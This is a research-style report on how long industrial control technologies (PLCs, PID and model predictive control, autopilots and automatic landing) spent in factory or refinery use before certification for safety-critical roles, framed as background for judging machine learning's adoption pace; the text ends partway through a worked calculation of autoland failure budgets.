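# How long control technologies matured before safety-critical use, and whether machine learning is skipping that period

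## What is a maturing period, and how is it measured?

A control system is a device or program that measures a process and acts on it to keep it where it should be. A kitchen oven contains a simple one. The cook sets 180 degrees, a sensor reads the temperature inside, and a thermostat switches the heating element on when the reading drops too low and off when it climbs too high. This is called feedback, which means using the measured result of one action to correct the next. Feedback also holds a chemical reactor at its working temperature and an airliner at its altitude, though with much more elaborate rules than switching something on and off.

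A control technology's maturing period is the time it spends in lower-stakes use before regulators accept it where a failure could kill. Many kinds of automatic control spent years in factories and refineries, where a failure mostly cost money, before regulators accepted them for such uses. Machine learning, a family of methods that derive a system's behaviour from data instead of from rules that engineers write, is already moving into cars and clinics. To judge whether it is moving too fast, or no faster than earlier technologies did, we need to know how long those technologies took. That length is uncertain even for a well-documented technology like the programmable logic controller, for which one can defend a figure of about 15 years or of about 33.

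### Safety-critical roles and certification

A role is safety-critical if a failure in it can directly kill or seriously injure someone. The term describes the job rather than the device, since the same chip can run a car's radio or its brakes. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, reserves the term for systems like railway interlocking, which stops signals and points from contradicting each other. An oven's temperature controller falls into a milder class, "safety-related", because the risk is small. But Ladkin (2019) applies both terms to the same systems, such as a level-crossing control that should stop cars and trains from crossing at the same time.

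Certification is a regulator's or standards body's formal acceptance of a system for a stated role, and it covers only that role. The certifier may be a government agency, as with aircraft, or a private inspection organisation such as the German TÜV companies. In 1991, TÜV certified the Tricon, a controller made by Triconex, for the emergency shutdown of industrial plants. The Tricon was not certified for nuclear use until 2001, according to *Milestone Dates*, a chronology from Schneider Electric, which now owns Triconex.

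### Four dates

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that replaced wired relays in machine control. A relay is an electrically operated switch. Before about 1970, factories used cabinets full of relays to carry out control logic (such as "start the drill only if the clamp is closed"), and changing the logic meant rewiring the cabinet.

The date a technology was invented is often disputed, as it is for the programmable logic controller (PLC). Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs* dates the earliest known document on the PLC to January 1, 1968, when Dick Morley of the small engineering firm Bedford Associates wrote a 12-page memo. But engineers at General Motors and at the relay maker Struthers-Dunn were working towards much the same device, and a competitor later challenged Morley's claim to have invented it.

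First industrial use is easier to date because deliveries to customers leave records. Digital Equipment Corporation delivered its PDP-14 in June 1969 to General Motors, which installed it on a gear-grinding machine. Two rival models had followed by November.

First safety-critical use is the least clear of the four. In a recollection published by ISA, the automation engineers' society, the safety specialist Paul Gruhn says that general-purpose PLCs served in some safety applications from the 1970s and that purpose-built safety PLCs were available from the early 1980s. He does not identify a first plant. The industry then had no agreed method for deciding how well such a system had to perform, and no register of who had installed one.

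There are also two claims to the first certification. PROCESS Worldwide's *Milestone Safety Technology*, a trade-press history of the German firm HIMA, dates the H50, "the first TÜV-certified programmable safety system", to 1986. Schneider Electric says the 1991 Tricon was the first programmable system with TÜV certification for emergency shutdown. Both claims may be true, since Schneider's is limited to emergency shutdown. These are company accounts, and 1986 is the natural date to use if it proves correct.

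From here on, "lag" normally means the time from a technology's first industrial use to its first certified safety-critical use. This report uses those two dates because they are the most likely to be documented. But people relied on PLCs for their safety up to a decade or so before anyone certified the technology, so the lag overstates how long PLCs were in use before anyone's safety depended on them.

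### Method, platform and product

A second source of confusion is whether a date refers to a method, a platform or a product. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) gives a typical safety function, in which a valve opens to let water into a vessel when the temperature reaches a certain value. That rule is a method, as is PID control, which acts on the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The platform is the hardware that carries out the method, and the product is a particular model that somebody sells.

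The three can have very different histories. In the 1970s and 1980s the programmable platform had to mature, but the method of tripping a valve at a threshold was already old. Gruhn writes that relays have been used in safety applications for almost a century, and hardwired electronics came between relays and the PLC. PROCESS Worldwide's *Milestone Safety Technology Smart Safety* describes an earlier HIMA controller, built from transistors and without software, which the firm developed after a failed electronic component caused an explosion at a nearby chemical plant. TÜV certified that controller too.

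The lag nearly disappears when it is counted by product. Triconex shipped its first Tricon in 1986 and had it certified five years later. The Tricon was a triple-redundant machine designed for safety work from the start, so it was hardly used for low-stakes work and relied on experience with factory PLCs instead. How much of that experience carried over is debatable, because a safety PLC is built differently. Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003) describes a safety PLC as having several test points in each logic circuit, and output circuits with more than one device able to cut the current. Some of the time between factory use and safety use was therefore spent building a different machine.

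### Failure-rate targets

Certifiers need some notion of how rarely a system must fail. Two sets of numbers recur throughout the subject.

In civil aviation, the best-known limit on the probability of failure is one in a billion per flight hour (10⁻⁹). The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, applies it to "catastrophic" failure conditions, which would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less severe conditions have looser limits of about one in ten million per flight hour for "hazardous" ones and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

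The billion has a humble origin. In the 1960s British regulators working on Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left systems a budget of one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided the budget equally:

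10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA first adopted the number in its circular *System Design Analysis* (1982), which also accepted a satisfactory service history as evidence for functions one level below critical.

This figure is the allowance for a single failure condition, not the permitted crash rate of an airliner. A hundred such conditions may together add up to 10⁻⁷. The FAA adds that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable an applicant calculates it to be. Meeting the number is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

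The arithmetic also depends on the size of the fleet. Thomas reproduces another derivation, by John Rushby, which assumes 100 aircraft of a type flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in all. If each aircraft has a hundred failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures over the fleet's life is one. For 5,000 aircraft flying the same hours each, it is about fifty. Modern production runs do reach the thousands, but the FAA keeps the old value because, combined with fail-safe design, it has continued to give acceptable safety in service.

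Outside aviation, the usual measure is the safety integrity level (SIL) from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. There are four levels, and level 4 is the strictest. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fisher, 2001) gives the ranges for levels 1 to 3, and level 4 continues the pattern.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous use) |
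|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

There are two columns because a shutdown system is idle most of the time. Abrahamsen (2010) defines "low demand" as no more than one call a year and no more than twice the frequency of the system's proof tests. For such a system, the useful number is the chance that it fails when needed. If a reactor overheats once in ten years and its shutdown system fails one time in 200, which is within SIL 2, the reactor will overheat without being shut down about once in 2,000 years. Brakes and flight controls work all the time, so engineers count their failures per hour.

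These levels look more exact than they are. Redmill warns that standards differ in how they derive the levels, and that engineers often misunderstand them. The levels are least exact for software. Sammarco and Fisher hold that engineers can predict how often components will wear out, but not how often design mistakes, which include all software bugs, will cause failures. Thomas disagrees, arguing that a bug always causes a failure in the same circumstances, but those circumstances arise at random, so the failure can be given a probability. Thomas seems right in principle, but measuring a very small probability is still a problem. Nuclear regulators, whom Thomas quotes, treat any claim of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system with "extreme caution". The aviation figure is 100,000 times smaller, ignoring the difference in units.

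### The PLC's lag, counted two ways

Control Engineering's publisher estimated at the time that factories had installed around 2,000 PLCs by 1972, three years after the first deliveries. If a PLC breaks down, a production line stops. Each PLC cost $3,500 to $7,000, while even a minicomputer installation could cost $200,000.

PLCs came later to emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants, in the 1980s. Purpose-built models went on sale early in the decade, HIMA's certificate dates from 1986, and Triconex had sold its hundredth system by 1987. Counting from 1969, the lag is about 15 years, or 17 if measured to the certificate.

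The general rules came afterwards. When computers first took over safety functions, people found poor planning, inadequate safety requirements and weak procedures for validating software, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia. *Safety related programmable electronic systems* (Bell, Clark and Pearson, 1988) records that Britain's Health and Safety Executive published guidelines in June 1987. According to Brazendale (1995), feedback on those guidelines showed a demand for a generic standard. The eventual result was IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The fifth of its seven parts, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, is dated 1998, two years after an American standard for the process industries came out.

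Another role is the emergency stop on a factory machine, which in the United States falls under NFPA 79, a National Fire Protection Association standard. Control Design's *There's safety in machines* (2007) reports that the 1997 edition required hardwired electromechanical components for every "Category 0" emergency stop, which cuts power to all moving parts at once. Software could handle gentler, controlled stops. The 2002 edition also allowed programmable systems for Category 0 stops if a testing body had listed them for that purpose. Any single failure had to bring the machine to a safe state and keep it there until someone fixed the fault, and an electromechanical device still had to make the final cut in the power.

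From 1969 to 2002 is 33 years.

| Event | Year | Years after first factory use |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose PLCs in some safety applications | 1970s | 10 or fewer |
| Purpose-built safety PLCs on sale | early 1980s | 11 to 14 |
| TÜV certifies HIMA's H50 | 1986 | 17 |
| TÜV certifies the Tricon for emergency shutdown | 1991 | 22 |
| US process-industry standard | 1996 | 27 |
| IEC 61508 | 1998 | 29 |
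| NFPA 79 permits programmable emergency stops | 2002 | 33 |

Technical difficulty probably explains only part of why the period was 33 years for machinery, about twice as long as for chemical plants. Part of the delay was specific to the United States. ABB's *50 years of PLC innovation* claims that the first safety PLC for machinery appeared in 1994, and Thomas Pilz, who ran the North American arm of a German safety firm, blamed NFPA 79 itself for the gap in sophistication between the United States and Europe. The publishing schedule also contributed, since NFPA 79 had no new edition between 1997 and 2002. On the technical side, Christopher (2006) points out in *Machine Safety Update* that failures of solid-state devices are hard to anticipate unless the device has sophisticated self-monitoring.

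Permission did not lead to immediate widespread use, either. A year after the change, Control Design found no upsurge in programmable safety systems, and American customers were still specifying hardwired ones. An engineer at a packaging-machine builder said, "Until our customers specify it, we aren't using it." In mining, *Programmable Electronic and Hardwired Emergency Shutdown Systems* (2007) still described the move to PLCs as a growing trend, 38 years after the gear grinder.

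So a lag means little without specifying the role, the country and the event that ends the count. When comparing technologies, it makes sense to hold these fixed as far as the evidence allows, and to give a range where it doesn't.

### Two limits of any list of lags

Even with careful dating, the table has a selection problem, because a technology has a measurable lag only if it reaches certification. The early history of the PLC shows this on a small scale. Of the first three models that General Motors installed, only Bedford's survived. Digital Equipment, which had delivered first, left the business about two years later, largely because its controller was so awkward to program. If these had been three technologies instead of three models of one, two of them would have no end date and would be missing from the table. The table can therefore show how long successful technologies took, but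 not how often low-stakes use weeded out something that would have been dangerous, which may be the most valuable thing a maturing period does.

The lag is also hard to measure for recent technologies, because not enough time has passed for long lags to appear. Suppose true lags are spread evenly between 5 and 35 years, with an average of 20. Among technologies that entered industry in 2010, an observer in 2026 can see only lags of 16 years or less, which average about 10.5. The observer would wrongly conclude that acceptance had become nearly twice as fast. Including each uncertified technology as "at least 16 years so far" partly corrects this error.

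## What did control methods go through in factories and refineries?

PID control is the oldest and most widely used of the industrial methods that later moved into aircraft, cars and medical devices. A PID controller sets its output u by adding three terms:

u = Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

Here e is the error (the set point minus the measured value), ∫e dt is the error accumulated over time, and de/dt is the error's rate of change. Somebody has to choose the numbers Kp, Ki and Kd for each installation.

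Take a 50-litre tank that heats a stream of water from 20 to 60 degrees. Holding it at 60 takes 5 kW. At some point during warm-up the water is at 56 degrees and rising by 1 degree a minute, and the accumulated error is 30 degree-minutes. With Kp at 2, Ki at 0.1 and Kd at 3 (in kilowatts, degrees and minutes), the heater's power is

2 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 + 3 × (−1) = 8 kW

The first term supplies most of the heat while the tank is cold. With that term alone, the tank would never reach 60 degrees, because at 60 the error is zero and so is the heat. The tank would settle a little below 58 degrees, where the remaining error produces just enough power to hold the temperature steady. The second term closes this gap by growing until it supplies the whole 5 kW by itself. The third term is negative here because the error is shrinking, so it reduces the heater's power before the water overshoots.

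### A battleship and a rayon plant

In 1922, Nicolas Minorsky, a Russian-born engineer, worked out why a controller needs all three terms by analysing how ships are steered. *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships* (Bennett, 1984) recounts that he treated a good helmsman's skill as a matter of timing that equations could describe. Earlier inventors had turned the rudder in proportion to the heading error, which worked on small vessels but failed on large ones. Minorsky showed that this happened because a ship's inertia grows faster with size than the friction that damps its swings. With proportional steering alone, a steady wind would also hold a ship permanently off course, much as the heat demand holds the tank below 60 degrees. An integral term removes that error.

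The US Navy tried Minorsky's automatic steering gear on the battleship *New Mexico* in 1923. Minorsky later wrote that the trials had used the version with integral action, but Bennett checked the published circuits and found that they had not. The gear moved the rudder according to the heading error and its rate of change, and the ship swung 2 degrees to either side. When Minorsky added a term for acceleration, the rudder needed to move no more than 2 or 3 degrees. The Navy removed the gear anyway. One of its captains explained that the personnel at sea were "very definitely and strenuously opposed to automatic steering". The Sperry Company, whose director described part of its method as "an unscientific dodge", succeeded commercially instead.

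Factory engineers came up with the same three terms, largely without knowing about Minorsky's paper. Their controllers ran on compressed air. A small flap moved towards or away from a nozzle, which changed the air pressure behind the nozzle, and that pressure moved a valve. In Foxboro's early models, a change of 1% of the instrument's range was enough to move the valve between fully open and fully closed, so in practice the controller was an on-off switch. Many makers advised customers to send part of the steam through a second valve and set that one by hand. *Development of the PID Controller* (Bennett, 1993) estimates that American customers bought more than 75,000 automatic controllers between 1925 and 1935, most of them on-off devices.

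Engineers improved controllers by fixing what broke in use. Clesson Mason of Foxboro filed a patent in 1928 for a smoother controller, and an oil refinery installed one. It reportedly controlled well, but repeated flexing kept fracturing its diaphragms, and it had to be removed. Mason's next design, the Stabilog of 1931, had proportional and integral action and used welded steel bellows that could survive the flexing. It sold poorly until Foxboro relaunched it in 1934 with a brochure explaining how it worked.

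The derivative term came from work at a rayon plant. Part of the process turns lumps of cellulose into fluff, which insulates the thermometer and delays its reading, so the temperature oscillated under proportional and integral control. Ralph Clarridge, of the Taylor Instrument Companies, remembered that a restriction in an air line had once made a controller "kick" ahead of a change. Taylor's engineers tried this at the plant on March 20, 1935, and it worked. For four years they fitted it only as a special order. In 1939 Taylor brought out a redesigned Fulscope controller on which the user could adjust all three terms. Foxboro's Stabilog of the same year also had three terms, but the factory had to fix the derivative and integral part at one of four settings.

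The lag for PID control can therefore start in 1935 or 1939. This four-year difference matters little when the lags last decades. Starting from Minorsky's paper would add at least 13 years when no factory used the complete method.

### What the plants taught

Bennett attributes the quick progress of the 1930s to American managers, who wanted controllers badly enough to put up with their faults and buy the next model once the maker had fixed them. The makers' field engineers worked inside the plants, where they tried out the research department's ideas and reported problems to head office, often with a suggested remedy. Theory lagged well behind practice. A. Ivanoff, a British specialist, wrote in 1933 that temperature regulation was "a vast practical edifice on negligible theoretical foundations". Bennett thinks this was only partly true, and that the real problem was that engineers lacked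 a common language for what they knew.

Choosing the three numbers was one of the harder problems. John Ziegler of Taylor, quoted in Åström's *Process Control*, recalled that adjusting a controller on a chemical still by trial and error was "almost a life's work". In 1942 Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published a procedure for choosing the numbers. The engineer switches off the integral and derivative terms, raises Kp until the process oscillates steadily, and records that critical gain and the period of the oscillation. The engineer then sets Kp to 0.6 of the critical gain, the integral time (Kp/Ki) to half the period, and the derivative time (Kd/Kp) to an eighth of it. If the tank began to oscillate steadily at 5 kW per degree with a period of 8 minutes, Kp would be 3, Ki 0.75 and Kd 3.

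The recipe was very influential, but Åström considers it flawed because it uses only two facts about the process and leaves the loop too prone to oscillate. It also requires deliberately pushing the process to the edge of instability. A chemical plant can do that for a few cycles and discard some product, but it would be too dangerous on an airliner carrying passengers.

A second problem is integral windup, in which the accumulated error grows far beyond anything the equipment can act on. The problem isn't apparent from the PID formula, which doesn't include the equipment's limits. Suppose the tank's heater loses power for an hour while the controller keeps running, and the water is on average 30 degrees too cold. The accumulated error rises by 1,800 degree-minutes, which at a Ki of 0.1 adds 180 kW to the power the controller demands. When the power returns, the heater stays at full power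 past the 60-degree set point and on towards boiling, because the accumulated error falls only while the water is above the set point. The usual fix is to stop accumulating error whenever the heater is at its limit.

Sensor failure is harder to deal with. If the thermometer sticks at 50 degrees, the controller responds as if the tank were cold and will keep turning up the heater indefinitely. *Direct digital control at the threshold* (Kloch and Schoeffler, 1964) describes a partial solution from the computer schemes of the early 1960s. The computer first compared each reading with its allowable limits. If the reading fell outside them, the computer sounded an alarm and returned control to the operator. This check catches a thermometer that reads 400 degrees, but it misses one stuck at 50 because that reading is within the limits.

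Both the tuning procedures and the alarms depended on someone being able to take over. In an alternative Ziegler-Nichols test, the engineer first switches the controller to manual, then makes one sudden change and records how the process responds. Manual takeover was an ordinary part of running a plant, during tests and start-ups as well as emergencies.

### Computers with something to fall back on

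Process companies in the 1950s were wary even of electronic PID controllers. *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) mentions doubts about the reliability of vacuum tubes and, in petrochemical plants, the danger of fire. Computers raised the same doubts. *Computers in Process Industry Control* (Gunning, 1958) listed proof of sufficient reliability as one of three practical steps towards putting a computer in the control loop. *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control* (Stout and Williams, 1995) says that this idea was well established by the early 1950s but had to wait for computers that were small, reliable and fairly cheap.

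Digital control was tried in an aircraft before it reached factories. In 1954 a Hughes Aircraft computer steered an airplane for the US Air Force by adjusting the set points of an analogue autopilot. According to the textbook *Measurement and Control Basics*, the losing bidder for that contract, Ramo-Wooldridge, repackaged its own computer for industry as the RW-300. But the Hughes flight was an experiment, and no regulator had accepted the computer for carrying passengers.

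In March 1959, Texaco began using an RW-300 computer on a polymerisation unit at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The computer took in 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Five moved the reactor's feed valves directly, and the other nine only changed the set points of ordinary analogue controllers. According to the Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas*, the system made the plant more efficient and reduced the cost of replacing catalyst. Using computers to adjust the set points of analogue controllers remained common. An engineer who worked with the later IBM 1800 in paper mills recalls, in *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), being "a bit spooked" on first seeing the controllers' knobs turn by themselves.

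Direct digital control was a bolder step, in which the computer replaced the analogue controllers and operated the valves itself. Monsanto tried it for three months from March 1962 on ten loops of a distillation column in Texas City. All ten responded at least as well as before. In November 1962 the British firm ICI started up a much larger system at its soda ash works in Fleetwood, where a Ferranti computer handled 224 measurements and 98 control loops. Bennett says it ran for three years, but the Science Museum Group's *Argus 200 process control computer* dates the installation from 1962 to 1969.

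The drawback was that the whole process now depended on one computer and might stop if it failed, whereas a failed analogue controller took out only one loop. Prospective users, including Monsanto and DuPont, therefore asked for 99.95% availability, or about four hours of downtime a year. Kloch and Schoeffler estimated that the computers of 1964 would have to become ten times more reliable to achieve this. The FSQ-7, the $30 million duplicated computer central to American air defence, also averaged four hours of downtime a year.

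This was still a modest request by aviation standards. If each outage lasted an hour, 99.95% availability would allow one failure in 2,000 hours, which is 500,000 times the rate that the FAA accepts for a single catastrophic failure condition. Plants could tolerate this because many early schemes kept analogue controllers on the critical loops, and these took over automatically if the computer missed its deadline for updating an output. The established instrument makers promoted this arrangement keenly because it also preserved their market for analogue controllers.

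By 1965 more than 1,000 digital computers were in use in industrial control. Their service history is substantial, but much of it comes from computers that only adjusted set points or had a back-up, so it is much weaker evidence of how safely a computer would have run a process alone. The plants themselves were dangerous, since a refinery can burn or explode, but the stakes were low for the controller largely because other equipment and people could keep its faults from causing a disaster.

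### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the fixed PID formula with a plan that a computer works out afresh at every step. On the water tank it would go like this:

1. Engineers build a model by changing the heater setting and recording how the temperature responds. Here an extra kilowatt warms the tank by about 0.3 degrees in the first minute and by 8 degrees in the end.
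2. Starting from the latest measurement, the computer predicts the temperature over a fixed period ahead, say an hour. This period is the prediction horizon.
3. The engineers have also given it constraints: the heater can deliver between 0 and 15 kW, and the water must stay below 65 degrees.
4. The computer searches for the sequence of heater settings that keeps the predicted temperature closest to 60 degrees within those limits, usually with a penalty for abrupt changes.
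5. It applies only the first setting in the sequence.
6. A minute later it takes a new measurement, discards the old plan and starts again from step 2.

The computer discards most of each plan because the model is never exactly right, and each new measurement lets it correct the prediction. This method gains little over PID for one heater and one thermometer, but it is more useful when many variables affect each other. The largest installation in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) had 283 inputs and 603 outputs.

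Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version in 1973, and a French group described its own applications in 1976. The motive was profit, because a refinery unit usually earns most when it runs right up against several of its limits at once. If the tank's product were best just short of 65 degrees, and the temperature varied by 3 degrees, the operator would have to aim for 62. If better control cut the variation to 1 degree, the operator could aim for 64. The French group reported a gain of $150,000 a year from one refinery column.

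Refineries also suited the method because they are slow. An MPC controller there typically runs about once a minute, which left enough time for the calculation even on early computers. It normally sends set points to PID loops, which run every second and move the valves. In *Embedded Optimization Methods for Industrial Automatic Control*, Ferreau, Almér and colleagues contrast an installation where an operator can block the computer's result with an "embedded" one, which must produce a good enough answer on time with nobody checking. In a car, the calculation may have to finish within 10 to 100 milliseconds, which is too fast for an operator to check the result.

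Some crude responses to trouble were acceptable because operators and PID loops could take over from the computer. Sensors fail, valves reach their limits and operators take variables out of the computer's control, and any of these changes the problem the computer has to solve. In one simulated refinery unit, an oxygen analyser failed and left the controller with two temperatures that responded almost identically to its inputs. A supervising program detected this and stopped the controller from trying to control one of them. With that program switched off, the controller made erratic adjustments. One leading product would shut itself off, in some cases with a warning message, when it could not find an acceptable solution. That is reasonable in a control room, but much less so in a machine that needs continuous control and has nobody to take over.

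Qin and Badgwell counted more than 4,600 applications through 1999, over twice as many as in their survey about five years earlier. Of those they could classify, 67% were in refining. The total is rough because the suppliers decided what to count as one application. A car-engine controller sold in thousands of copies might count once. The total also left out systems that operating companies had built in-house. Undated slides from AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, put the later total at tens of thousands, still mostly in oil and petrochemicals.

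The same survey found that none of the products fully used the mathematics that could guarantee stability. Suppliers relied on simulation, which cannot cover every combination of limits, and industrial users did not consider stability a serious problem. Thousands of working installations suggest the users were right about refineries, but a certifier would have good reason to ask for more evidence before approving such a product for use without an operator.

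### Which methods industry took up

In March 2018 the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked its 77 members how much practical impact various control methods had achieved, and 66 replied. Some of the results, from Samad (2018) in *IFAC Industry Committee*, are below. Robust control is designed to tolerate a stated amount of error in the model, and nonlinear control deals with processes whose response is not proportional to the input.

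| Method | High impact now | Low or no impact now | High impact expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 44% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |
| Game theory | 5% | 76% | 17% |

These figures are opinions from a committee with about as many academics as industrial engineers, so 18% does not mean that 18% of plants use adaptive control. The ranking is still informative. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Industry Engagement with Control Research* that model predictive control came out of industrial practice, while the robust, adaptive and nonlinear methods, which rank far below it, are the "crown jewels" of control theory.

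Adaptive control failed to build up a service history even though customers wanted it. A controller that retunes itself would save a plant a great deal of engineering work, but Qin and Badgwell found only two adaptive MPC products on the market, which they attributed to the difficulty of making adaptation work on real processes. An adaptive controller had also contributed to a fatal accident on a research flight in 1967. A more limited form of adaptation did sell well, in PID controllers that tune themselves, some of them only on request.

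Companies have used some of the other methods successfully but kept this confidential, according to Samad and colleagues. The ratings also depend heavily on who is answering. Among respondents from the process industries, 9% rated adaptive control as high-impact, against 29% of those from aerospace, although only 14 people were in the aerospace group. Long use in factories is a common route into safety-critical work, but some methods reached aerospace without it. The optimal control theory of the 1960s, which computes the best action from a mathematical model, found early use there because engineers could derive accurate models of a missile or spacecraft from physics. Refineries had no such models, and the theory had little effect on them.

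A control method that succeeds in industry is not immediately adopted in aircraft. Samad and colleagues note that commercial airliners still fly on PID loops, with settings that change according to flight conditions, and cite certification as one reason. The products are also made differently. A refinery's controller is built for that one plant, which can afford to keep an engineer on site to adjust it. PID control in an insulin pump or model predictive control in a car has to work in thousands of identical copies, and correcting a mistake may mean a recall.

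## How long did automatic control take to be trusted in passenger aircraft?

Airlines were using autopilots about 20 years after the first well-known demonstration. Automatic landing in thick fog took about 27 years from the start of British research. Digital flight control took 16 years counting from the first test aircraft, or 29 from the first refinery computer. Comparing these periods meaningfully also requires knowing what the pilot could still do by hand when each technology failed.

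### Autopilots

In 1914 the American inventor Elmer Sperry and his son Lawrence demonstrated an automatic stabiliser for aircraft in Paris. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* describes how four gyroscopes kept a small platform level inside the aircraft. When the aircraft pitched or rolled, a chain of electrical, mechanical and pneumatic parts moved the control surfaces to level it. The device responded to both the error and its rate of change, eight years before Minorsky explained why that helps. It also adjusted the strength of its corrections to the airspeed, an early form of the adaptive control that later contributed to the X-15 accident.

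By the mid-1930s, several airlines were using Sperry autopilots on long flights. Because this date marks use rather than certification, the 20 years are only roughly comparable with the PLC's 17.

The aircraft had also become easier to control. *Computers Take Flight* (Tomayko, 2000) recounts that designers in the 1920s went back to "inherently stable" aircraft, which tend to return to level flight by themselves. Pilots got tired on long flights, and some earlier aircraft had needed attention every few seconds. A stable aircraft was easier to build an autopilot for and easier to fly by hand if the autopilot broke.

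Although an aircraft is safety-critical, its autopilot has a low-stakes role in cruise, because the pilot usually has time to deal with a failure. If the autopilot lets a wing drop at 3,000 metres, the pilot switches it off and levels the aircraft, much as a refinery operator could take over from the computer. Some risk remains, because an autopilot can push a control surface hard to one side or drift so gently that nobody notices.

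Pilots have little time to correct an autopilot error near the ground. An airliner on approach descends at about 3.7 metres per second, so it is 8 seconds from the runway at a height of 30 metres and just over 1 second away at 5 metres. The same autopilot can therefore go from a low-stakes role to a safety-critical one within half a minute, with no change in the hardware.

Engineers could automate a whole flight long before airlines would rely on automatic control. In the late 1940s, a C-54 transport flew from Newfoundland to England controlled entirely by a program on punched cards, while its pilots watched. No airliner landed automatically with passengers aboard until 1965.

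### Landing in fog

Britain set up its Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945. A former member, writing in the forum thread *The development of Automatic Landing*, says it began at two airfields, RAF Woodbridge and RAF Martlesham Heath. Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, called the plan "a long term attack" that would not affect the facilities available in the next few years. In the meantime, airlines would use the instrument landing system (ILS), whose radio beams guide an aircraft towards the runway but leave the touchdown to the pilot.

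McManus reports in *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques* that the unit showed an aircraft could land itself with an extended version of a standard autopilot, a radio altimeter to measure height and an automatic throttle. An early version followed the ILS beams down, then steered by the magnetic field of a cable on the ground for the last stretch. In tests in all weathers, it landed much more accurately than pilots did by hand in good visibility. But this version had only one channel, so airlines still faced the problem of what would happen if something broke.

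The Royal Air Force adopted automatic landing before the airlines did. In December 1962 the Minister of Aviation told Parliament that the system had made over 10,000 safe landings and was coming into use in V bombers and Argosy transports (Hansard, 1962). He was still discussing a civil version for two airliners, the Trident and the VC10. Even if none had gone wrong, 10,000 landings were only enough to establish with 95% confidence that the accident rate was below about one in 3,300, which is far too weak a guarantee for an airline.

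On 10 June 1965 a Trident made the first automatic landing by an airliner in scheduled passenger service, according to the FAST Museum, which preserves a Trident cockpit, but the system was not yet relied on to land the aircraft. Regulators sort landings into categories by how little the pilot can see, and they approved the Trident for progressively lower visibility, one step at a time. The approval dates below come from *Trident autoland*, another forum thread, where a contributor copied them from an unnamed website, so they may be inaccurate.

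| Category | What the pilot must be able to see | Trident approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The runway, by a height of 60 metres | some systems by 1966 |
| 2 | The runway, by a height of 30 metres | 1968 |
| 3A | Enough for the last moments of the landing and the run along the runway | 1972 |
| 3B | Only enough to taxi | 1975 |

In Categories 1 and 2, a pilot who can see the runway at the stated height can finish the landing by hand, and otherwise climbs away. In Category 3, the pilot may not see the runway until it is too late to correct much. So 1972 is a better end date than 1965. It is 27 years after the unit's founding, though only about ten after the RAF began using the system.

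Two claims complicate these dates. The FAST Museum also says that the first "genuinely blind" landing in scheduled passenger service was on 4 November 1966. The forum thread lists a Trident landing at Heathrow that day too, but it is hard to see how an airline could have carried paying passengers on it if only Category 1 approvals existed at the time. The French Caravelle may also have been certified for Category 3 landings before the Trident. The same thread dates the Caravelle's certification to early 1967, after 3,500 automatic touchdowns, which would shorten the 27 years to 22.

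The regulators were working out their rules as they went. Mayes (1968) reported in *Autolanding and Safety* that the British requirements on blind landing existed only as technical notes and working drafts. Mayes, who worked for the instrument maker Smiths Industries, didn't blame the Air Registration Board, then Britain's certifying body, for its reluctance to devise arbitrary regulations for such a new operation.

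### The failure budget

The British target was no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, or 10⁻⁷ per landing. Engineers could not realistically fly enough tests to demonstrate this, so they divided the target among the possible causes of an accident and calculated whether each part of the system stayed within its share. The following example uses round numbers, not the historical ones.

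Suppose half of the target goes to accidents in which nothing breaks, such as a gust pushing a working aircraft off the runway. A quarter goes to the radio beams on the ground. That leaves a quarter for the autopilot:

10⁻⁷ × 1/4 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per landing

Now take a single autopilot channel that fails once in 1,000 hours, and suppose that a failure is deadly only in the last 36 seconds, which is a hundredth of an hour:

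10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per landing

One channel is therefore 400 times too unreliable. Improving it 400-fold would be extremely hard, so the alternative is to carry more than one.

With two channels, a comparator can detect a disagreement but can't identify which channel is wrong. It can only disconnect both and return control to the pilot. Engineers call this "fail-passive". It works well in Category 2, where the pilot can see the runway, but poorly at a height of 10 metres in fog.

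With three channels, two can outvote the third and carry on with the landing, which makes the system "fail-operational". The Trident had three. The autopilot now lets the aircraft down only if two channels fail in the same 36 seconds. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about

3 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per landing

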